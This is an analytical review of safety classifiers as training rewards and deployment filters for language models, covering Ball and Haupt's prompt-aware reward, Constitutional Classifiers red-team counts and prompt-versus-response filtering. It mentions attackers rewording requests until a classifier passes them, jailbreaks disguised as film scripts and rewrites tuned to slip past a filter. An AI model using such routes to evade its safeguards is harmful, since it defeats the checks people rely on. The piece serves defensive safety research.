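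To avoid that loss of quality, the team proposes switching on the adapter only when a classifier flags the prompt. Ordinary users would get the original model. The team tested several classifiers on harmful prompts and ordinary exam questions but didn't report a test of the whole system, so the last column of the table is an estimate. It assumes that the original model would give unsafe answers to 50% of the harmful prompts the classifier misses, and the adapted model to 3% of those it catches.

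| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Exam questions left alone | Estimated unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56% | 99% | 24% |
| Mistral, asked to classify the prompt | 84% | 98% | 11% |
| Small network reading Mistral's last token | 87% | 99% | 9% |
| Larger network reading every token | 95% | 85% | 5% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues consider the small network a good balance, but even with it, the estimated rate of unsafe answers is three times the rate with the adapter always on. Most of those answers come from the 13% of harmful prompts that the classifier misses. The larger network misses fewer but would send 15% of exam questions to the adapted model.

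The exam questions are also an easy test for false alarms, because few of them sound harmful. Harmless questions that do sound harmful, such as how to kill a process on a computer, would be a better test.

Mistral identified 84% of the harmful prompts when asked to classify them, yet it gave unsafe answers to half of them when asked to respond. The generator therefore already has much of the information in a prompt label, and every method in this section has to train it to use that information when responding.

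### What the label controls, and what a wrong label costs

The designs differ most in what happens when the label is wrong.

| Design | What the label controls | Harmless prompt labelled dangerous | Dangerous prompt labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and colleagues | Which response ranks first | Favours a refusal | Favours an answer, but disallowed content still ranks low |
| *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* | Which model scores the answer | Safe answers and refusals earn the same | A general reward model decides |
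| Yuan and colleagues | Which safety policy applies | No refuse-or-comply label; a wrong category applies the wrong policy | No refuse-or-comply label; a wrong category applies the wrong policy |
| Yao and colleagues, R1 | Whether refusing or answering pays | Favours a refusal | Favours any answer, however dangerous |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Which version of the generator answers | Slightly worse answer | Original model answers, with no extra protection |
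| Ball and Haupt | Whether unsafe text is good or bad | Favours the most dangerous-looking answer | Favours safe-looking responses, including refusals |

The safest designs still check the response after a prompt is labelled harmless. Mu and colleagues rank disallowed content low whatever the label. TARS has a weaker check, because GRM mainly measures whether an answer completes the task. But when GRM also scored answers to harmful prompts in an ablation, the balance of safety and refusals was similar, so occasionally mislabelling a dangerous prompt as harmless should do little damage. R1 has no such check and gives bomb-making instructions the full reward if the prompt is mislabelled as harmless.

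Ball and Haupt's reward is unusual because correct labels damage the generator. In the other designs, more accurate labels should improve it, except in how R1 treats ambiguous requests.

An occasional wrong label can matter less during training, because the generator sees thousands of prompts and correct labels on similar requests can outweigh it. This may be why rule-based rewards worked even though people disagreed with about one label in eight. Consistent errors are more dangerous. If the classifier misses every jailbreak written as a film script, the generator learns from a wrong label each time.

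When the label decides which model receives each prompt at deployment, its errors don't average out. Each missed prompt goes to the less careful model, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the classifier lets it through.

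## Does a safety classifier judge responses better when it sees the prompt?

A safety classifier usually judges responses better when it sees the prompt, because many responses make sense only as answers to a particular question. But it may give the prompt too much weight and flag a good answer to an alarming request. These errors will also affect any generator trained on the classifier's score.

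### One reply to two questions

A user asks, "Can I use my charcoal grill on the patio?" and the generator replies, "Yes, that is fine." Another user asks the same thing about a bedroom and gets the same reply. This is good advice for the patio, but following it in a bedroom could kill someone, because burning charcoal gives off carbon monoxide.

A classifier that reads only the response must give both replies the same score. The best it can do is average over the prompts that lead to that response:

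$$t(y)=\sum_x P(x\mid y)\,t(x,y)$$

Here P(x | y) is the probability that the prompt was x, given that the response was y. If one in ten of these replies endorses something dangerous, the ideal score is 0.1, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lets all of them through. *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) uses the term "context-sensitive unsafety" for this kind of problem.

A classifier that also reads the prompt can tell the patio case from the bedroom case, but it can wrongly penalize a good response because the prompt is alarming. Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's private messages, and the generator rightly declines and suggests talking to the partner about whatever is causing the worry. If most of the alarming prompts in the classifier's training data came with unsafe responses, the classifier may have learned to treat an alarming prompt as evidence against any response.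 It might give this refusal a score of 0.6, and the user would get a fixed refusal without the advice.

Developers can try to counter this. The Qwen Team trained its guard model on pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that it wouldn't treat a word like "make" as a sign of danger. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the model also classifies whether a response is a refusal, separately from whether it is safe. The four-billion-parameter version scored 94.6 out of 100 (F1) at recognising refusals on XSTest. The model may still label a refusal unsafe, but developers can use the separate refusal label to look for those cases.

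### What the prompt adds

The most direct test is in *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), which introduced a dataset for testing safeguards. It compared classifiers that read both the user's instruction and the response with classifiers that read only the response. All of them used Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs. Including the instruction generally improved results, especially when the task was to identify what the response did, such as following the instruction directly or giving a balanced statement. This makes sense, because judging whether a response follows an instruction requires knowing the instruction. Longformer is much less capable than current guard models, so the size of the gain may not carry over to them.

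A higher benchmark score also doesn't prove that a classifier judges responses better. In many datasets, dangerous prompts tend to come with unsafe responses, so a classifier can score well by recognising the prompt and ignoring the response. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) found this problem in public safety datasets. The prompt alone predicted response safety well across a full dataset, but did little better than chance among prompts with both a safe and an unsafe response.

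The response still carried information after this correction. Kadadekar converted responses into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) and scored each one using the difference between the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. On 1,743 pairs of responses to the same prompt, one version of this method ranked the safe response higher 73% of the time without the prompt. Some of that accuracy may have come from style, because a classifier using only surface features such as length and punctuation also did better than chance. A full guard model would probably do better than either.

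Matched pairs are a good test for a classifier that will supply a training reward, because GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt. A classifier that mainly recognises dangerous prompts could score very well on an ordinary benchmark and still be useless for ranking eight responses to one such prompt.

### What the response adds

Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, measured how much a classifier gains from seeing the response as well as the prompt. They ran 6,000 prompts through seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and got 41,944 usable prompt-response pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, another language model, labelled a response harmful if it complied with a malicious intent. Two people also labelled 1,050 of the pairs. Gemini agreed with one person on 95% of these pairs and with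 the other on 93%, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

Although 53% of the prompts were labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Whether a prompt got a harmful response also depended on the model. At least one of the seven models responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18.

Part of the gap between the prompt labels and the response labels comes from their definitions. About 84% of the malicious labels mark prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions but don't necessarily ask for anything harmful. The Qwen Team reports that prompt labels also vary more between datasets than response labels do. It suspects that some dataset creators accept borderline prompts because they assume the generator will handle them well, while others flag them as a precaution.

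Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers before and after fine-tuning them on these pairs. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are guard models that can read both prompts and responses. The others are two smaller detectors, DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2, and a decision model called LAYA. The table shows AUPRC, which measures how well a classifier finds harmful pairs without flagging safe ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036 here.

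| Classifier | Before fine-tuning, prompt only | Before, prompt and response | After fine-tuning, prompt only | After, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Every classifier did better when given the response, and Llama Guard 3 improved the most. After fine-tuning, it flagged 88% of the harmful prompt-response pairs, and 75% of the pairs it flagged were harmful. When the other four classifiers were given only the prompt, more than half of the pairs they flagged were safe.

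The prompt-only scores may be too low. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned each classifier on prompt-response pairs, then removed the response for the test, so the input was unlike the training data. They acknowledge that a classifier trained only on prompts might do better. They also didn't test any classifier on the response alone, so their results show that the response matters a lot, but not how much the prompt adds to it.

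The low scores before fine-tuning are a concern for anyone who plans to use an existing guard model as a reward. When Llama Guard 3 was given both the prompt and the response, only 17% of the pairs it flagged were harmful by the study's definition. Some of those disagreements reflect different safety policies, but training would still push the generator toward the guard model's policy, whether or not the developer agreed with it.

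With only the first 30% of a response, the fine-tuned classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the AUPRC they had with the whole response. Llama Guard 3 rose from about 0.05 with no response to about 0.78 with the first 30%. The other four classifiers made most of their gain within the first 10%.

This is somewhat reassuring for Ball and Haupt, who cut their training responses short, because a response's opening usually shows whether the generator is refusing or complying. But the responses in this test came from models that hadn't been trained against the classifier. If a generator is rewarded mainly for its openings, those openings may become less predictive of the rest of the response.

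### Reading the whole exchange

Anthropic's first *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked the prompt with one classifier and the response with another that couldn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then checks the response alongside the conversation as the generator writes it. Both systems are meant to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

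Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack that worked on more than five of the questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 queries | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Rate per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Share of production traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
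| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The exchange classifier had the lower rate of vulnerabilities and also refused about half as much production traffic, roughly 380 requests per million instead of 730. Normally, a stricter filter stops more attacks but also refuses more requests. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many refusals were mistaken, but many probably were, because very few users ask for help with such weapons.

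The evidence on attacks is weaker than the halved rate suggests because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would have revealed about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer roughly one time in five.

The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the response classifier it replaced, which may explain some of the improvement. The new system guarded Claude Opus 4 and the old one guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so the difference in production refusals isn't simply the result of a looser threshold.

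Their paper also compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that *Constitutional Classifiers* reported. When the team rebuilt the older design for the comparison in the table, it already had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the improvement didn't come from reading the prompt and response together.

The exchange classifier's main drawback was the amount of computing it needed, which later versions fixed. The final system screens every exchange with a classifier that reads the generator's internal activations and needs very little computing, and it sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger model. Overall, it uses 3.5% as much computing as the older system.

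Judging a response while the generator is still writing it creates a problem in training the classifier, because each label covers a whole exchange. If an exchange turns harmful only in its last paragraph, ordinary training would penalise the classifier for treating the first paragraph as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues give more weight to the tokens where the classifier is most confident of harm, which removes most of that penalty. Ball and Haupt's shortened responses pose the opposite problem, because a classifier that rightly treats a harmless opening as harmless can't penalise harm that would have come after the cut-off.

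### Filtering the prompt, the response or both

A developer can also apply one classifier at different points. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter on the prompt, a filter on the response, and both together. Because this comparison tests where to put a filter, it doesn't show whether a classifier judges a response better when it sees the prompt.

They ran the comparison twice. Microsoft's own test used 1,250 prompts, many of them harmful. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 wrote the answers, the filter was Microsoft's commercial content filter, and humans provided the labels. The public test used 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. GPT-5 wrote the answers, the filter was an open one, and language models provided the labels. In the table, "useful" is the percentage of prompts for which the user saw a safe, relevant response,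 and "harmful" is the percentage for which the user saw a harmful one.

| Filter | Microsoft: useful | Microsoft: harmful | ToxicChat: useful | ToxicChat: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.00 | 3.68 | 95.79 | 1.33 |
| Prompt only | 47.84 | 1.28 | 84.31 | 0.28 |
| Response only | 85.68 | 2.40 | 92.55 | 0.62 |
| Both | 45.84 | 0.96 | 83.20 | 0.19 |

Filtering only the response kept the system most useful, while filtering both the prompt and the response exposed users to the least harm. In Microsoft's test, adding a prompt filter to the response filter blocked an additional 18 harmful responses and 498 useful ones. In the public test, it blocked an additional 24 harmful responses and 529 useful ones.

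Those losses look worse than they were for ordinary users, because a refusal counts as useful if it responds to what the user asked. In Microsoft's test, the prompt filter blocked 622 prompts, only 41 of which human annotators had labelled safe. Most of the lost responses were therefore safe replies to harmful requests, many of them presumably refusals, and a standard message replaced them. With both filters, the system blocked 65 safe prompts, compared with 26 when it filtered only the response.

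The differences nearly disappeared in normal use. Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 real inputs from two days of production traffic. Without the prompt filter, the system blocked about 38 fewer safe prompts and showed about two more harmful responses. Privacy rules prevented anyone from reading the conversations, so these figures rely on automatic labels.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the response filter works well because current generators already decline most harmful requests, so the filter has little to catch. A developer couldn't rely on this after training with Ball and Haupt's prompt-aware reward, which made generators write many more harmful answers. A prompt filter would be more useful for a generator like that. It is also more useful for systems that take actions, because a response filter may run only after an action has caused harm.

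Microsoft's filter was not very accurate on responses. It blocked 16 harmful responses and missed 30, and it also blocked 104 that were safe and relevant. Hu and colleagues note that both filters they tested are better suited to short, prompt-like text than to long answers.

### What would a generator learn from these mistakes?

Ball and Haupt trained generators on a classifier's judgements, as did the Qwen Team, but neither study isolated the effect of showing the classifier the prompt. The answer is therefore an inference from how the rewards work.

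Take a classifier that raises the score of every response to an alarming prompt by 0.5. With the rejection-minimising reward, −t, this does no damage, because GRPO cancels anything that all the responses in a group share. With Ball and Haupt's guard-only reward, |t − 0.5|, it reverses the lesson:

| Response to an alarming request | Accurate score | Guard-only reward | Score raised by 0.5 | Guard-only reward |
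|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Partly harmful answer | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

When every response to a prompt scores above 0.5, the guard-only reward equals t − 0.5, which is the same as the prompt-aware reward for a prompt labelled unsafe. A classifier that gives the prompt too much weight could therefore recreate the reward that made Ball and Haupt's generators more harmful, even though the developer never used a prompt label.

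Llama Guard 2 probably rarely flagged good refusals in the guard-only runs. Most of the test prompts were jailbreaks or harmful questions, yet the filter blocked few of the larger generators' responses before training, so Llama Guard 2 can't have been flagging many of their good refusals. A stricter classifier could flag many more.

If a classifier's score depended only on the prompt, all eight responses would get the same score and the generator would learn nothing. In practice, the scores would differ slightly for irrelevant reasons, and GRPO would magnify those differences.

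A generator trained against a classifier that can't see the prompt would learn different habits. Suppose someone asks about using the grill in a bedroom, and the classifier gives "Yes, that is fine" a score of 0.10 but gives a careful warning about carbon monoxide 0.20 because it mentions poisoning and death. Both −t and the guard-only reward would then be higher for the dangerous reply. A reward model that sees the question could correct this, but only if the extra reward it gives the warning outweighs the difference in safety scores.

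False alarms could also teach a generator to avoid naming a danger, even when the user needs to hear about it. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they used a second language model to rewrite blocked responses. In Microsoft's test, rewriting raised the share of useful responses from 85.68% to 95.04% without exposing users to more harm. But the team had tuned the rewriting model's instructions partly to get its text past the filter, and reviewers who read 109 rewrites found that they often used more general language. Some rewrites related to self-harm left out a crisis line or similar resource that the original response had included, though the reviewers didn't measure how often this happened. Tuning instructions is a weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, which would apply the same pressure to the generator itself.

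The −t reward therefore only requires the classifier to rank the responses to each prompt correctly, so it does no harm if an alarming prompt raises all their scores. The guard-only reward also requires good refusals to score below 0.5, however alarming the prompt. A developer could check this before training by scoring several responses to the same alarming prompt, including at least one good refusal.

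## How far do the results carry to other settings?

Ball and Haupt repeated parts of their experiment with a different training algorithm, judge and classifier. Harmfulness fell in every check, though only slightly in one, and helpfulness often fell too. But these checks covered only the full and guard-only rewards. The prompt-aware result rests on one training run per generator, one judge, one training algorithm and one classifier.

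The table shows how the 7B model's scores changed. The first row is the original guard-only run, which used GRPO, Llama Guard 2 and GPT-4.1. Each of the other rows names the part that Ball and Haupt replaced.

| Replacement | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmfulness | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.03 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| PPO as optimiser | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | −0.24 | −0.39 | 0.07 |
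| ShieldGemma-2B as classifier | −0.89 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| Granite-Guardian-125M as classifier | −0.31 | −0.37 | 0.14 |

### Why did PPO barely change the generator?

Neither of the PPO changes was statistically significant, although the reward was the same as before, possibly because the reward left little room for improvement. Most of the base models' scores were already below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most responses earned at least 0.40 out of a possible 0.50. GRPO magnifies small differences in reward because it divides by the spread within each group. PPO usually scales its training signal across a whole batch of prompts, which leaves those differences small. If this explanation is right, GRPO's scaling, which may have ruined the 0.5B model, may also have produced the 7B model's gains.

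*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) found a similar gap on a task unrelated to safety, calling software tools correctly in several languages. With the same reward and training budget, GRPO scored 66.9 for correct calls and PPO 58.4. The paper also attributes the gap to GRPO's direct comparison of responses to the same prompt.

The settings may be the cause instead. PPO has to train a second model to predict rewards, and one pass through 7,880 prompts may not have been enough. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compared the two algorithms on a safety task and found both sensitive to their settings, so it searched over many configurations and reported the best run. Ball and Haupt list only one configuration for PPO.

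The prompt-aware reward might still be harmful under PPO, even though PPO's result with the guard-only reward was weak. The guard-only reward treats a clear refusal and a blatant answer to a dangerous prompt alike, but the prompt-aware reward can score them 0.90 apart. PPO could learn from a gap that large, provided the generator sometimes sampled the blatant answer.

A developer could also test the reward without training by using best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* found that this method came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and change from the original model, while GRPO and PPO fell short. Running it on the prompt-aware reward with the filter attached would show how much of the damage comes from the reward and how much from GRPO.

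### Do two judges agree?

For the judge check, Ball and Haupt had Gemini 2.5 Flash repeat GPT-4.1's evaluation of the guard-only generators. Each cell shows the change in helpfulness, followed by the change in harmfulness.

| Generator | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.73 / −0.25 | −0.84 / −0.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.03 / −0.17 | −0.24 / −0.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.04 / −0.05 | −0.20 / −0.24 |
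| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.04 / −0.09 | +0.15 / −0.04 |

Both judges' scores showed all four systems becoming less harmful, but Gemini's showed only the 14B model becoming more helpful. By Gemini's scores, the 7B model lost 0.24 in helpfulness after guard-only training, the same loss that GPT-4.1's scores showed after prompt-aware training. Guard-only training therefore no longer appears to reduce harm without also reducing helpfulness.

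Some of the helpfulness loss may not matter to ordinary users. Gemini rated the untrained 7B model at 0.47 for harmfulness, while GPT-4.1 rated it at 0.19. If a bare refusal replaces a complete and very harmful answer, the helpfulness and harmfulness scores both fall by 3. Harmfulness fell by more than helpfulness for both the 7B model and Gemma, so replacing such answers could explain their entire helpfulness loss. Results for each type of prompt would settle this, but Ball and Haupt report only averages for Gemini's ratings.

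Ball and Haupt note that the gains in both safety and helpfulness persist for their most powerful model, the 14B, but its improvement is hard to trust because its starting score is the least plausible of the four. Gemini scored the other three untrained models 0.24 to 0.33 points higher on helpfulness than GPT-4.1 did, but scored the 14B model 0.55 points lower. That made the largest model the least helpful of the four, behind even the 0.5B model. Gemini may have given it lower scores because of its style, or there may have been a mistake in the evaluation.

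Gemini's ratings of the 0.5B model are also puzzling. After guard-only training, this model refused nearly everything, and GPT-4.1 gave the system a harmfulness score of 0.01. Gemini gave it 0.31, so at least a tenth of the responses, after weighting, counted as harmful. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, warn that absolute rates from different evaluators aren't interchangeable. Changes in scores are usually more comparable, but here the judges disagreed even on whether helpfulness rose or fell.

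With a second judge, prompt-aware training would probably still appear to make the larger generators more harmful, because the reward favours unsafe text and Gemini was the stricter judge for three of the four untrained systems. I expect the size of the helpfulness loss to depend much more on the judge.

### What happens with a weaker classifier?

The large falls in harmfulness with ShieldGemma-2B and Granite-Guardian-125M start from a much higher base. Ball and Haupt always evaluate the untrained generator behind the filter they are testing, and the weaker filters let more of its harmful answers through. The same untrained 7B model scored 0.19 with Llama Guard 2, about 0.46 with ShieldGemma and about 0.51 with Granite Guardian.

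Training removed about five sixths of the measured harm with Llama Guard 2 and about three quarters with each of the other two classifiers. Their final scores of 0.11 and 0.14 are still well above Llama Guard 2's 0.03. A weak classifier does damage both during training, when it rewards some harmful text that it misclassifies as safe, and at deployment, when it lets the same kind of text through.

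These figures suggest that a developer with a weak filter should replace it before training anything. Switching from Granite Guardian to Llama Guard 2 took the untrained system from 0.51 to 0.19, most of the way to the 0.14 achieved by training against Granite Guardian. The stricter filter would make the system somewhat less helpful, since Llama Guard 2 blocked 88 of the untrained 7B model's 1,000 test responses.

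The helpfulness losses probably have different causes. With Granite Guardian, helpfulness fell by 0.31 and harmfulness by 0.37, so losing detailed harmful answers could explain the whole drop in helpfulness. With ShieldGemma, helpfulness fell by 0.89, about two and a half times as much as harmfulness. Unless most of the lost harmful answers were only mildly harmful, the system must also have become less useful in other ways, perhaps by refusing harmless requests.

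The choice of classifier matters even more for the prompt-aware reward, which depends on the classifier catching blatantly harmful answers. A weak classifier would probably make the result worse. A much better one might prevent the rise in harmfulness, although users would still lose the explanations and safe alternatives that the reward penalises. Testing other classifiers is the missing check most likely to change the conclusion.

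### Long prompts and short answers

The ICML version of the paper adds long-context prompts to the benchmark. According to its abstract, Ball and Haupt's main method makes outputs safer across the benchmark while maintaining or improving their utility. This is useful evidence, since a classifier could easily miss a dangerous request buried in a long document. But the more serious limit is on the length of the answer, which longer prompts don't address.

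Training capped each response at 96 tokens, whereas responses in Latif and colleagues' GRPO runs averaged roughly 750 to 790. The cap probably distorts the results less for simple requests, where the opening shows whether the generator is refusing, than for long technical answers that become dangerous gradually.

The 96-token limit would be a much bigger problem for a model that reasons before it answers, because the reasoning could easily use up all the tokens. The classifier would then score only the reasoning. With the prompt-aware reward, the generator might learn to use alarming language in its reasoning about dangerous requests, whether or not it went on to answer them. Latif and colleagues avoid this problem by grading the reasoning and the answer separately and giving no reward to a response without a final answer.

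Reasoning also affects how safe the generator is before this training begins. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose at all four sizes, including from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model. The increases were statistically significant at the three smallest sizes. A filtered system built around a reasoning model may therefore start with more harmful answers to catch.

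The check on reward weights is the least informative. Doubling the safety term in the full reward made almost no difference to the 7B model. The prompt-aware reward contains only the safety term, so GRPO would cancel the doubling completely.

### Would other generators respond in the same way?

All four generators date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Ball and Haupt compressed the generators' weights to four bits each so that each training run would fit on a single graphics processor. Larger and newer generators trained at full precision could behave differently.

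Three of the four generators are Qwen2.5 models and the other is Gemma 2. With only one Gemma model, the results can't separate the effect of model family from the effect of size. The 0.5B Qwen model collapsed under guard-only training, but no small Gemma model was tested, so it is unclear whether small models in general would collapse. Gemma was the only generator that became more harmful after training on the reward model alone. Size probably doesn't explain this, because Gemma's size is between those of the two larger Qwen models, but the cause could be the Gemma family, this particular model or chance.

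*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) has a better design for testing whether results carry across models. It reports GRPO training on eleven models, including five sizes of Qwen1.5 and two sizes each of Gemma 1.1 and Llama 2, so researchers can compare sizes within a family and then check whether the pattern holds in another.

Model families can differ widely in how often they give harmful responses. *GR-SAP* (2026) compared four open models on four sets of safety prompts, with WildGuard as the judge. On average, 0.6% of responses were harmful for OLMo 2, 3.7% for Llama 3, 12.4% for Qwen2.5 and 37.3% for Mistral. On one set of jailbreak prompts, 41.5% of Qwen2.5's responses were harmful, compared with 1.5% of OLMo 2's.

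These jailbreak rates matter because GRPO can reinforce only what the generator samples. If they applied to every prompt, 99% of Qwen2.5's groups of eight responses would contain at least one harmful answer, but only 11% of OLMo 2's would, so the prompt-aware reward would have far fewer harmful answers to reinforce in OLMo 2. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* describes existing safety training as a kind of filter on what GRPO can explore.

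A generator with stronger safety training might therefore suffer less from the prompt-aware reward, though it wouldn't be fully protected, because even among eight refusals, that reward favours the one that looks least safe. The generator might also gain less from the guard-only reward, since *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* argues that GRPO's safety signal weakens when the sampled responses behave alike.

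### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No outside group seems to have published a replication of any of the experiments. No 2026 paper that cites the study has turned up, though one that mentions it only in passing would be easy to miss.

A replication would take fairly few resources. Ball and Haupt have released their code, and each run needs one Nvidia H200 processor. They say they reported a single training run because they had limited computing resources and many ablations. We would learn more from repeating the prompt-aware run several times, with a second judge and a stronger classifier, than from checking the guard-only reward again.

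The closest independent evidence comes from studies that used other rewards. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, guard-only training also made a generator safer, but only by making it refuse extremely often, a problem that the report's hybrid reward avoided. *InvThink* (2025) uses a reward of 1 minus the highest risk score that a moderation service gives the response, which is the rejection-minimising reward plus a constant. A variant also subtracts 0.3 when the generator refuses a prompt that a safety judge considers safe. This uses prompt information to discourage unnecessary refusals, but it never rewards the generator for writing something unsafe, so it doesn't test the reversal that Ball and Haupt tried.

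### What if most users ask harmless questions?

Even if the results replicated exactly, the effect on a real service would depend on what its users ask. Jailbreak prompts make up about half of the weight in Ball and Haupt's averages, but presumably a much smaller share of the prompts an ordinary chatbot receives.

Suppose that 95% of prompts are harmless and 5% are jailbreaks. Prompt-aware training changed the 7B model's helpfulness by +0.12 on harmless prompts and −0.54 on jailbreaks, so the average change would be

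$$0.95\times 0.12+0.05\times(-0.54)\approx +0.09$$

The table repeats this calculation for all four generators and sets the results beside the published averages.

| Generator | Prompt-aware, study's mix | Prompt-aware, 95% harmless | Guard-only, study's mix | Guard-only, 95% harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −0.25 | −0.59 | −0.73 | −1.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.24 | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
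| Gemma 2 9B | −0.22 | +0.08 | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.04 | +0.04 |

For the 7B model and Gemma, prompt-aware training goes from clearly worse than guard-only training to slightly better. With a mix of harmless and jailbreak prompts, the 7B model's average helpfulness rises once more than about 82% of the prompts are harmless, and exceeds the guard-only result at about 91%. The 14B model still does better with guard-only training. The 0.5B model looks much worse under both rewards because it lost most of its helpfulness on harmless prompts.

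I wouldn't rely on an advantage of 0.02 or 0.03, because a second training run could easily erase it. The calculation also reweights only the test results. If 95% of the training prompts had also been harmless, the reversed reward would have applied much less often, and the generators might have changed less.

The new mix doesn't make the prompt-aware system safe. The 7B model's harmfulness on jailbreak prompts still rises from 0.28 to 0.41, but jailbreaks now have so little weight that this adds less than 0.01 to the average, and a tiny fall in harmfulness on harmless prompts is enough to cancel it. A developer who looked only at averages over ordinary traffic could conclude that prompt-aware training had made the system more helpful without making it less safe, even though it had become easier to misuse.
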